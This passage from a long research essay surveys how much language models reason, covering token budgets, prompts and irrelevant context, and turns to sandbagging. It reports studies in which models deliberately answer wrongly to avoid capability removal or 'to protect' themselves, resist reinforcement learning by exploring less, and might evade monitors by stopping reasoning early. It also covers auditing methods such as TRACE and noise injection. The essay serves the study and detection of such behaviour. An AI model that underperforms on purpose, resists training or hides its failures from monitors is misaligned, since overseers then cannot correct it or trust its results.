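| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

Models mostly worked through the exam in the order given and put less effort into each later question. The average correlation between a question's position and the effort put into it was −0.34. On the 20-question exams, DeepSeek V4 Flash did substantial work on fewer than five questions and wrote nothing about 69% of the questions.

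Harder questions got more tokens, but Fan and colleagues think this was because the models got stuck on them rather than setting tokens aside for them. If the models had been planning, difficulty should have mattered at least as much when the budget got tighter, but its influence fell by two-thirds.

The models also chose poorly which questions to work on. Fan and colleagues estimated each question's value per token from a separate run in which the model had a large token budget. In the 10-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the questions a model chose had a 59% overlap with the best ones, the same as random choice would give. The models spent about a third of their tokens on questions they got wrong even with the large budget.

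That comparison is a little unfair, because a model can't know in advance which questions it will fail or how long each will take. The point values are a fairer test, since the model only had to read them. Suppose two questions look equally hard, one is worth 14 points and the other 2, and there is room for only one. A model weighing the effort of thinking against the reward would choose the 14-point question, whichever came first.

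Telling the models to plan their budget helped them reach more questions. On the 20-question exams, the five smaller open models did substantial work on 54% of questions instead of 40%. They spread their tokens more evenly but still largely followed the printed order, and the correlation between the effort they spent on a question and the points it was worth fell from an already weak 0.16 to 0.08.

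Answering questions in the order they appear does no harm when the easiest and most valuable ones come first. When Fan and colleagues put the hardest questions first and made them worth the least, the two DeepSeek V4 models still worked roughly in order, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 points. The tendency to work in order was even stronger in a test on short Python programs, where the order of work matched the order of presentation almost perfectly and had almost no correlation with point values (about 0.02).

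Each model wrote one continuous trace, so it had to estimate how much of the budget it had used. Misjudging this could explain why it used up the budget before reaching the later questions, but not why it didn't start with the questions worth the most.

### Encouragement, money and things models prefer

Other researchers have tried to motivate models with words. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough to predict new ones with 94% accuracy. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Depending on which of two versions of the prompt the model received, winning would bring about an outcome it ranked either high or low.

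If those preferences worked as incentives, the first version should have produced better writing. Three other language models judged the results without knowing which version was which. The researchers used the same method to compare other cues:

| Comparison | Share of decided contests won by the first | Clear effect in |
|---|---|---|
| Urging the model to do its best vs. no urging | 76.8% | 25 of 28 model–task pairs |
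| "World-class" writer vs. "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Outcome the model ranks high vs. low | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |

The first row shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect improvement. The models did better work when asked to, but not when success would lead to an outcome they preferred. In a further comparison, tying success to a harmful cause made the writing worse, with a win rate of 40.5% against a prompt that named no cause. This could be a mild form of refusal, or the models could have lowered their effort because of what success would lead to.

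Zhou and Ackerman measured writing quality instead of reasoning tokens, so a model might have thought longer without writing better. Urging also made the writing longer, by about 66 words in the incident reports, and the judges tended to prefer longer work. A model may also have had little reason to believe that a sponsor would save lives if its essay won.

Offering models money for correct answers also had no detectable effect on their accuracy in *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. But there was little room for improvement, because models already got every addition right, and a limit of 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, restricted how much longer they could think about the hard tasks.

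Discouraging prompts lower a model's effort more reliably than motivating prompts raise it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short messages before more than 1,300 varied tasks. When the message described the task as meaningless or futile, all five models wrote shorter responses, and a language model judge rated those responses lower on effort and performance. Messages meant to motivate had mixed effects. The threat of losing money had a larger effect than the promise of gaining it for every model except Llama 3.1, much as it does for people.

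The resemblance to human motivation may be superficial. The futility message said there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try hard, so a model that was only following instructions would respond in the same way as one that had lost motivation. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o, that don't produce a separate reasoning trace, so "effort" here means the length and apparent care of the answer.

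*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) measured hidden reasoning in a small experiment on GPT-OSS-20B. Some prompts praised caution and others praised confident, concise answers to the same arithmetic problems. Praise for caution added about 550 characters of reasoning, and the model made 4 confident mistakes, compared with 8 under praise for confidence. At high effort, it answered 19 of 24 problems correctly when caution was praised and 16 when confidence was praised. At medium effort there was no difference. A difference of three problems is too small to establish a gain in accuracy, but the longer reasoning suggests that tone can change effort when the task and the effort setting stay the same.

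### How irrelevant text shortens thinking

An agent's context rarely contains only the problem at hand, and by the fiftieth step it may be full of old files, search results and error messages. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested whether unrelated text affects how long a model thinks. They gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

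All five models reasoned less after the extract. GPT-OSS-120B's average reasoning fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy from 73.8% to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning fell less, from 23,090 tokens to 19,879, and its accuracy dropped 2.5 points. Unrelated earlier conversation could have a similar effect, which fits Anthropic's description of Claude thinking less per request as a conversation grows. The largest cut was 74%, for Gemini on science questions after an earlier exchange, yet its accuracy fell by less than one point. As with length penalties, some of the lost reasoning was useless. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems.

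The traces show no sign of confusion. When a model mentioned Shakespeare, it noted that the text was irrelevant and moved on. The reasoning got shorter mainly after the model had found a candidate answer. In one Qwen3 model's traces, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, and the part after it by 36%.

To isolate the cause, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from reasoning traces that were almost finished and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the context held only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem. It also wrote "Wait" half as often with the extra text. The reasoning up to that point was the same in both cases, so the extra text must have made the model more likely to stop.

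The model also became more confident. When asked to rate its confidence partway through traces it had written without the extract, it gave the top rating 62% of the time with only the problem in view and 90% of the time with the long text added. An agent that uses the stopping rule has good reason to stop checking an answer when it is more confident in it, so it would be applying the rule correctly to a bad estimate of whether the answer is right.

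A prompt asking for maximum effort didn't help much. It lengthened GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning by about 14% with or without the irrelevant extract, so the extract still cut reasoning length by 51%. With the extract, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell slightly, from 64.0% to 61.8%, while Gemma's and Qwen's rose by 3 to 4 points. The prompt and the surrounding text seem to affect length separately. A user who writes "think very carefully" at the end of a long session may still get less reasoning than she would by default in a new one.

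Removing irrelevant text from the context improved Gemma's accuracy more than asking it to think more. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of Gemma's shortened reasoning traces. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still in the context, and to 71.8% with it removed. Gemma scored 72.7% when given only the problems.

### Weighing costs or following habits

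Ignoring a promised reward may be rational, since a model can't spend $1,000 and there is good reason to doubt that anyone will pay. That reasoning doesn't apply to exam points, because the models had been told to maximize their score and could do it by reading the numbers. Nor does it justify responding to irrelevant text, although misplaced confidence might cause a sound rule to give the wrong result. A longer context does make each new token take somewhat more computation, but a few hundred unrelated tokens shortened one Qwen model's reasoning by 18%, far too much for the extra computation to explain.

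Learned habit explains more of the results. Models have seen many examples in which "do your best" comes before careful work, and few in which question 14 deserves attention before question 1. Rodionov and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on example solutions, some with irrelevant text in front. Before that training, the Shakespeare extract shortened the model's reasoning from 2,671 tokens to 1,908. Afterwards, it shortened it only from 2,869 to 2,806, though the training hadn't taught the model when thinking is worthwhile. The extract still lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before training, so the model had learned to reason at the normal length without getting the full benefit of the extra reasoning.

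A model can learn to adjust how much it thinks if training varies the penalty for using tokens. Inkling was given an effort value and a token penalty during reinforcement learning, and it now thinks longer at higher effort settings. The models in the token-cap experiments were each trained with a single budget and kept to it. Rewarding every correct answer equally also gives a model little incentive to favor more valuable problems. Fan and colleagues mention one method, ROI-Reasoning, that trains models to solve or skip problems of different value under a shared budget, although it keeps the order of the problems fixed.

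None of these experiments gave an agent a realistic job with tools and told it that a mistake would be expensive, and a frontier model might respond to that warning better than a small model responds to exam points. On present evidence, though, an engineer who wants an agent to take more care with a payment system should raise the effort setting, start a fresh session and name the tests the agent should run, rather than rely on telling it how much money is at risk, which may have no effect.

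## When an agent might think less on purpose

Suppose the engineer asks her coding agent why a program crashes. The agent reasons for a few hundred tokens and blames the wrong function. Three things could explain the short trace and the poor answer:

- The agent can't do better. It would have blamed the wrong function however long it thought.
- Training taught it to spend little. It could have found the fault with more thought, but it stops early on every task of this kind, much as the models trained under tight token caps did.
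- It spent little because of what would follow from doing well. It would have thought longer if finding the fault hadn't also led to something it tends to avoid, such as retraining.

The engineer can address inability by using a better model, and a developer may be able to correct learned economy by training with a looser cap or a smaller penalty. Strategic under-deliberation is harder to address, because the agent might work hard wherever it expects no bad consequence, including where the engineer checks.

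Strategic under-deliberation on a test is a form of sandbagging. A model can also sandbag without thinking less, by working out the right answer and giving a different one. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that developers induce, by instructing or training a model to underperform, from sandbagging that arises from a model's own learned objectives. Most of the evidence so far comes from induced sandbagging.

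### Hidden action

Economists call the engineer's difficulty hidden action, or moral hazard. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, analyzed an employer who sees a worker's results but not the worker's effort. The worker's utility is

U(w) − V(a)

where w is pay, a is effort and V is how unpleasant the effort is. More effort tends to improve the results, but luck matters too, so one bad result doesn't prove that the worker was idle. Holmstrom assumes that the worker dislikes risk. Otherwise the employer could avoid the problem by letting pay rise and fall with the full value of the results.

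Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) apply the idea to AI agents in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*. In their model, a client sees neither the agent's ability nor its actions and can pay only according to results. They also point out that a company charging by the token earns more from longer responses. Training could therefore lead an agent to think too little even though the company selling it profits from excess length.

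The comparison with a human worker is imperfect, since the engineer can often count the agent's tokens, though she can't see what another thousand would have found. Holmstrom's worker also holds back because effort is unpleasant, which corresponds to a high λ, the penalty per token. An agent that under-deliberates strategically holds back because success has a drawback, and it may have no aversion to effort.

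### A drawback to success

The earlier formula for the best length of reasoning, t*, can include this drawback. If success also brings the agent an unwanted consequence worth D, a correct answer is worth R − D to it instead of R:

t* = τ·ln((R − D)P/(λτ)), or zero if that is negative or D is at least R

These numbers are again illustrative. With R = 1, P = 0.9, τ = 2,000, λ = 0.0001 and no drawback (D = 0), the agent writes 3,008 tokens and is right 70% of the time. With D = 0.5, it writes about 1,622 tokens and is right 50% of the time. Once D reaches about 0.78, it writes no tokens, even though it still values success more than failure.

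An agent with no drawback to success, but with λ doubled to 0.0002, also writes 1,622 tokens and is right 50% of the time. Testing the two agents on more problems doesn't help tell them apart, because R − D and λ affect behavior only through their ratio, however hard the problem is.

A less able agent can produce the same result too. If its accuracy can never exceed about 58% but it approaches that limit quickly (τ = 834), it also stops at 1,622 tokens with 50% accuracy. To separate the three agents, someone has to change the setting:

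| Agent | As first observed | Consequence removed | Made to think for 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted consequence, D = 0.5 | 1,622 tokens, 50% | 3,008 tokens, 70% | 86% |
| Penalty on tokens doubled | 1,622 tokens, 50% | 1,622 tokens, 50% | 86% |
| Less able | 1,622 tokens, 50% | 1,622 tokens, 50% | 58% |

Removing the consequence works only if the agent believes it is gone. An agent that thinks the consequence will occur with probability q will act as if the drawback were qD. With D = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the agent writes 2,433 tokens and is right 63% of the time.

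An agent can have a reason to hold back even if it has no view about retraining or shutdown. Suppose training penalizes it for every token it uses on a long job, and finishing each part well leads to a harder part that earns little reward. Doing well then has a drawback. People similarly hold back when they expect a good month to raise their sales target.

If D is greater than R, the agent is better off failing. Thinking less can lower its accuracy only to the guessing rate, which is 25% on a question with four equally likely options. To score below that, the agent needs to know at least that the option it chooses is wrong. With D = 1.5, a guess has a 25% chance of a result worth −0.5, so being certain to fail is worth 0.125. At λ = 0.0001, the agent would write up to 1,250 tokens to be certain. It can therefore have a reason to think more in order to fail. This doesn't apply when the agent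 writes its own answer, since almost any number it makes up will be wrong.

### Failing on request

Capable models can score worse than a lack of thought would explain. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro four-option reasoning questions, on which both usually scored about 97%, and asked them to score lower. When asked for 60% of their usual score, Claude still scored 98.0% and Gemini 91.6%. When asked for 40%, they scored 22.4% and 12.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. When asked for even less, both scored 1.2%.

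A model that ignored the questions would score about 25%, so the models must have identified the right answers to avoid them. However, they were poor at hitting a middling score, which a model would need to do to pass for a weaker one. A role-play instruction lowered one frontier model's score to 32%, a more natural-looking drop, but the researchers couldn't use such instructions to target a particular score.

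Smaller models are less skilled at failing on purpose. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small open models to underperform on questions with ten options, where guessing scores 10%. Their lowest score in any of the four subjects was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it, but mostly by choosing letters from the middle of the list, so on physics questions whose correct answer was E, it scored 33 points higher than when it was trying to do well.

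Two of these models scored as low as 2.4% and 3.0% in one subject when told to pick the least likely answer. They evidently knew enough to avoid the right answers, but didn't use that knowledge when told only to do badly. The experiments by Gan and colleagues and by Cacioli test whether models can fail when asked, so they don't show whether a model would choose to fail on its own.

### When a high score has consequences

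Other experiments give the model a reason to fail. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics but also learned that developers wouldn't deploy it if it got more than half of the questions right. It scored lower than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning trace that it needed to underperform.

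Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, told three older models that a high score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. A plain statement of this had little effect. More alarming versions had a very large one. Accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic was:

| Model | Warned about low scores | Plainly warned about high scores | More alarmingly warned about high scores |
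|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |

The traces usually contained the correct calculation, followed by a decision to give a different answer. Models didn't always carry out that decision. When GPT-4o-mini's trace showed a plan to fail, it gave the right answer anyway on 4% of arithmetic questions and 78% of MMLU questions. In one case it wrote that it would choose $25,300 to protect itself, then submitted the correct answer, $23,000.

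Chaudhary argues that the models were protecting themselves and not just following instructions, since the plain warning hardly changed their scores. But at least some of the alarming versions included a direct order to stay below a certain score, whereas the plain one only stated what would happen. Chaudhary also replaced the traces of failed attempts with traces from the condition that encouraged high scores, and the models then nearly always answered correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the replacement traces already contained the right answer and could have corrected a model that failed for almost any reason.

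Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, tested whether it matters if a model believes a warning about the consequences of scoring well. They gave Kimi K2.6 ordinary data-analysis questions with a note saying that the test was a proxy for dangerous abilities and that developers would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it.

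The figure wasn't higher because in about half of the attempts, Kimi's traces showed doubt that the test was what the note claimed. In those attempts, it almost always answered honestly. When it accepted the note, it underperformed about 95% of the time. Haroen and colleagues then trained it on invented documents that made the note more credible. After that, it almost never doubted the note and underperformed on 96% of the questions. In the formula, the training raised q, the probability the model assigned to the consequence.

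This is the clearest evidence that expected consequences can determine whether a model does its best, because the model did well on the same questions without the note. However, Kimi had been instructed to pursue a goal covertly. Haroen and colleagues had first tested 13 open-weight models without such instructions, and found none that concealed its aims under oversight. The experiment shows what a model with a hidden goal would do, but provides little evidence of how common such models are.

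Summerfield and colleagues make this criticism of scheming research in general, which they compare to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. One chimpanzee, Nim, seemed to be forming sentences until the researcher studying him reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. A study that tells a model to hide its abilities, or comes close to telling it, risks the same mistake. Summerfield and colleagues want more control conditions and a clear statement of which ordinary explanation the results would rule out.

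### Resisting training by exploring less

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. If every rollout in a group fails, for example, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model could exploit this by avoiding successful behavior during training.

Researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B to fail at particular tasks, then tried to restore their performance with reinforcement learning. A model that had only been instructed to fail recovered within 100 training steps, while one trained to fail was still doing badly after 500. Another model passed about 65% of tests on ordinary programming tasks but only about 20% when the task appeared to belong to a safety evaluation, and reinforcement learning did not restore its performance on those apparent safety tasks.

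Whether reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy depended more on how the model failed than on how consistently it failed. On multiple-choice biology questions, one version tried to give any wrong answer and did so 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to more than 50%. Another version chose its answers by a fixed rule unrelated to the question. It followed the rule only 80% of the time, yet reinforcement learning didn't raise its accuracy.

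Jang and colleagues explain that a fixed rule makes the rollouts more alike, so GRPO has smaller differences in reward to use. Another reason may be that a model aiming for a wrong answer tends to work out the right one first, so when it slips, it gives the right answer and earns a reward. A model following an unrelated rule never has to solve the problem, so its slips are less likely to be correct. If so, a model could resist training better by not thinking about a problem than by solving it and lying.

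The researchers also tested frontier models that they hadn't trained to fail. When the prompt included little more than that the model was in training, the models rarely tried to resist. When it also included reasons to resist and ways to do it, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most models, though, failed on purpose more often to withhold dangerous information or do badly on the test than to influence training.

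Models were somewhat more likely to resist when they found the information themselves in files. Across 12 models, a language model judge classified 17.9% of attempts as exploration hacking when the files contained little information and 23.3% when they contained a lot. In many other traces, the model discussed the training but didn't then do worse. Jang and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about resisting training but usually aren't inclined to act on that reasoning. These frontier models were only told that they were in training, so the tests don't show whether the models could keep failing as their weights changed.

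### Would an agent do it by cutting its reasoning short?

The evidence from these experiments concerns wrong answers and reduced exploration, and none of them shows a model sandbagging by shortening its reasoning. The closest result may be Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models wrote worse when success would help a harmful cause, but it concerns writing quality, not reasoning length.

A model that wanted to fail a test would probably not do it by shortening its reasoning trace, which is inefficient because much of a typical trace comes after the model has found its answer. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), researchers cut traces off early and made the models answer. The models still solved more than 90% of the problems they had originally got right when given three-quarters of the trace, and about 75% when given half. To fail most of a test this way, a model would have to stop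 very early, and it would still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

A short reasoning trace that ends in a wrong answer might also attract attention. *BARREL* (2025) found that all five models tested wrote substantially more when they were wrong than when they were right, and the survey by Hu and colleagues cites other work with the same result. An auditor who knows this would find a short failure more suspicious than a long one. A short failure would look less odd if training had taught the agent to be brief on everything.

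Models also seem to reason more when they answer falsely on purpose. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, had three open models answer 210 multiple-choice questions truthfully or falsely. The three models' truthful traces were 10%, 51% and 68% shorter than their false ones. When lying, the models often identified the right answer, ruled it out and then compared the wrong ones. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) similarly found that models take longer to settle on an answer in deceptive traces than in honest ones.

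The instruction itself may account for some of the extra length. Morales and colleagues told the models to answer without caring whether the answer was true. That shouldn't require suppressing the truth, but the models wrote about as much as when lying, or more. In some traces, they used many tokens to work out what the role required, which a model that had learned to sandbag in training wouldn't need to do.

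Chaudhary's results don't point to shorter reasoning either. On arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini's traces averaged 260 words when it carried out a plan to fail and 259 when it planned to fail but answered correctly. Other tasks showed no consistent difference. The comparison leaves out traces with no plan to fail, so it can't show whether sandbagging traces are longer or shorter than honest ones.

A model might also be unable to shorten its reasoning at will. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, the 13 models tested followed instructions about the form of their reasoning at most 15.4% of the time.

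But stopping early may not require that kind of control. A model only has to make its end-of-reasoning marker more likely, and irrelevant text in the context is enough to do that. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that current models have little robustness to manipulation of how long they think. Training could link shorter reasoning to some feature of the context without the model writing down a plan to fail. Whether that behavior is strategic would depend on whether the model responds to the feature because of what it expects to happen if it succeeds.

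Stopping early also leaves less evidence in the trace. A model that works out the right answer but gives another has usually written the right answer down, where a monitor can read it. If the model stops before finding the answer, the trace doesn't contain it. The penalized model in the refactoring experiment skipped part of its work without mentioning it, and a model with a reason to fail could avoid detection in the same way.

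The case for truncation is strongest in open-ended work, where there is no answer key and nobody knows how much there is to find. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability on a test from holding back on safety-critical work such as security reviews, monitoring or alignment research. The paper describes models trained to search code for vulnerabilities but withhold the ones that are hard to find. An agent that stopped searching early could produce much the same report, listing only the obvious flaws.

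The reports would be equally bad for the engineer, but she might persuade the agent that withheld a vulnerability to reveal it. The agent that stopped early never found the vulnerability, so she would have to make that agent search again.

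## How effort could be audited

The simplest audit is to make the agent search the same code again for longer. If it finds serious flaws that it missed the first time, it could have done better than it did. An auditor can learn more by varying how much the agent thinks and recording how its accuracy changes.

### Setting the token budget

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a widely used tool for this. The auditor inserts the end marker to stop a trace, or replaces it with "Wait" to extend one. Extending the traces of the paper's own model this way raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%.

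*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) lengthens reasoning traces in two ways. The first adds "Wait" a chosen number of times without fixing the trace's final length. The second keeps adding "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens. The second method suits an audit better because every attempt at a given budget gets the same number of tokens.

The auditor has the agent attempt each problem several times and assigns each attempt a token budget at random, as Wang proposes. If the agent chose how long to think, it would tend to think longer on hard problems, and long thinking would look harmful. The auditor then plots accuracy against budget and marks where the agent stops on its own. If the better model in Zhou and colleagues' forced-budget experiment had stopped on its own at 2,000 tokens, the curve would show that another 4,000 tokens would have raised its accuracy by 12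 points. A customer can use the curve to decide whether she would have paid for the extra tokens, but it doesn't show why the agent stopped.

A low score under a tight budget may only mean that the model ran out of tokens before answering. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 left 99.47% of answers the same, because the model used only 2.9 more tokens on average. An auditor should therefore count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this. When the model under test used all 8,000 of its tokens without answering, the researchers recorded the missing answer and asked again, up to three times.

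The same token budget also restricts some models more than others. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models under limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a practically unlimited budget, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4,844 tokens and Qwen-3.6-Plus averaged 18,099. Models that normally wrote less tended to lose less accuracy when the limit tightened. Comparing an agent with itself under two conditions is therefore safer than comparing it with another agent.

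If accuracy stays flat as the thinking budget grows, the model may already have had enough tokens, or it may be stuck. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports both cases. On two easier mathematics benchmarks, 256 thinking tokens were enough, while on AIME some runs never settled on an answer, even with extra tokens. Starting such a run again tests the model's ability better than extending it.

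An agent forced to produce more tokens can also fill them with text that adds nothing to its reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that when training rewarded longer reasoning, later growth in length tended to come with more repetitive cycles. An agent that intends to fail can also use all the tokens it is given and still give a wrong answer.

### How early the reward is secure

An agent can also do too little work and score well, by using a loophole. Length won't reveal this, because a model that copies a leaked answer can still write a long and plausible derivation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a test called TRACE that measures how much of the derivation the model needed:

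1. Cut the trace at successive points.
2. At each cut, end the reasoning and make the model answer. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per cut.
3. Score the answers with the reward from training, loophole included, and average them.
4. Plot the average against the share of the trace used, and take the area under the curve.

If an honest solver earns nothing until 80% of the way through its reasoning and the full reward after that, the area is 0.2. If a model with a leaked answer earns the full reward from the 10% point on, the area is 0.9. TRACE flags a response whose area exceeds the same model's average before training.

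The researchers trained Qwen models in environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as a problem ID. They labeled a response as cheating if the model failed when they replaced this ID with a wrong answer. In another environment, the grader accepted any negative number.

Detection was measured by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were cheating with the share of cheating that the test caught. A perfect detector scores 1. On responses from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the ID loophole, TRACE scored close to 1, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the traces leveled off near 0.7. On programming tasks with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1.

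Reading the trace can miss the negative-number loophole. Some models worked through the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result, so their reasoning looked sound. When forced to answer early, they also gave negative answers, which TRACE detected. The researchers also grouped responses by TRACE score and had a language model compare the groups. The language model identified the ID loophole without being told what to look for.

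TRACE can fail in several ways. One small model stopped writing any reasoning, which left nothing to cut. On multiple-choice questions, a model can often guess from the options, so it needs less of its trace even when nobody has leaked the answer. If the model already cheats before training, the threshold starts too high. Ordinary overthinking also raises the score. A model that wasn't cheating but secured its answer as early as accuracy peaked in Guan and colleagues' truncation experiment would score about 0.64. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this inflation on clean questions, but they didn't test the correction. They also expect that penalizing high TRACE scores in training would produce models that secure the reward only at the end of the trace.

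The larger problem with using TRACE to detect under-deliberation is that it tests for reward that arrives early. An agent that stops too soon and fails never earns the reward, so its area under the curve is close to zero, like that of an agent that tried hard and couldn't do the task.

### Forecasting what more thought would buy

A budget curve describes the average problem, but an auditor may want to know whether the agent stopped too soon on a particular one. In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on to predict the expected reward after t more thinking tokens, given the question and the trace so far. The reasoning model's weights stay fixed. To make training data, they cut complete traces at regular intervals and sample an answer at each cut. Comparing the answers at 1,000 and 3,000 tokens then shows what an agent that stopped at 1,000 would have gained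 from 2,000 more.

If t more tokens would give a correct answer with probability p, and a correct answer is worth 1, they derive the threshold

g = 1 − λt/p

and continue while the best answer so far is worth less than g. With p = 0.6, t = 2,000 and λ = 0.0001, the threshold is 0.67. By this rule, an agent that stops with an answer worth 0.5 has stopped too soon. The rule assumes that the agent can keep whichever answer is better, though. If the new answer simply replaces the old one, 2,000 tokens gain 0.1 and cost 0.2, and the agent was right to stop.

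On four mathematics benchmarks, using forecasts to decide when three Qwen3 models should stop reasoning took up to 26% less compute than fixed budgets, at the same accuracy. The method was built to save money, and using it to audit agents is untested and could run into two problems. The forecasts improve as the reasoning progresses, so they are weakest early in a trace, where an under-deliberating agent stops. The add-on also learns from the model's traces, so if the model was holding back when the researchers collected them, the add-on will predict that more thinking doesn't help.

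### Reading a budget from actions

An agent's choices can reveal how far ahead it looked, even if nobody sees its reasoning. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. An observer who ignores limits on search would conclude that the agent's preferences had changed.

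One method for inferring an agent's effort from its actions assumes that the agent runs a search that could stop after any number of steps, such as looking 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method computes how likely the observed actions would be for each stopping point, and infers the agent's budget (how many steps it searches) and its goals together. On simulated agents with those five budgets, it recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a standard model that treats all mistakes as random noise. On human chess games, the inferred budgets correlated with the players' skill.

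The maze result is a best case, because the researchers generated the moves with the same search procedure that the method assumes. Nobody knows what procedure a language model follows when it plans, and the paper doesn't test the method on a language model. An auditor might get around this by giving an agent puzzles where each extra step of lookahead changes the best move. That would show only how far the agent looked ahead, not why it stopped there, because a penalty on tokens and a drawback to success can produce the same amount of lookahead.

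### Scores too low to be ignorance

Other tests look directly for deliberate failure. Neuropsychologists have long used forced-choice questions to catch patients who exaggerate memory loss. A patient who truly can't remember gets about half of two-option questions right by guessing, so one who scores far lower must be recognizing the right answers and avoiding them.

Cacioli tried this on the three small models described earlier, with ten options per question. With 500 questions for each combination of model and subject, a score had to be about 6% or less to be significantly below the 10% guessing rate. He decided in advance that the idea would pass if at least 3 of the 12 combinations scored that low, but none did.

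The test failed because the instruction to "deliberately underperform" doesn't require a model to find the right answer and avoid it. The one model that mostly followed the instruction, Llama-3-8B, favored letters in the middle of the list, which it could do without knowing the answer. The models also had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

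When told to underperform, Llama tended to pick E, which suggested another test. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) rotated the options so that the same answers appeared under different letters. Llama picked E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. While underperforming, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A, compared with an average of 38.0% when trying its best.

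An auditor needs only the answers to run this check, and it can flag a model whose overall accuracy looks ordinary. But Cacioli's main preregistered test was inconclusive. It required Llama to repeat the same letter on more than half of the questions after the rotation, and Llama did so on 37.3%. The skew appeared in the totals but not reliably on single questions. Only one model showed it, under an explicit instruction, and nobody has measured how often other stressful prompts produce the same skew in a model that is trying to answer correctly.

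The older test would easily catch the frontier models that Gan and colleagues asked to fail, because those models scored far below the guessing rate. A model that copies a weaker model's answers would pass both tests, and so would an agent that stops thinking early and guesses.

### Adding noise to the weights

Random damage should make a model worse. If a model is suppressing an ability, though, the damage may break the suppression first. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add small random numbers to a model's weights, retest it at about 100 noise levels, and repeat this five times. They divide the best score by the score without noise. Some of the ratios were:

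| Model and test | Trying | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 1.055 | 1.521 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | 1.075 | 1.515 |

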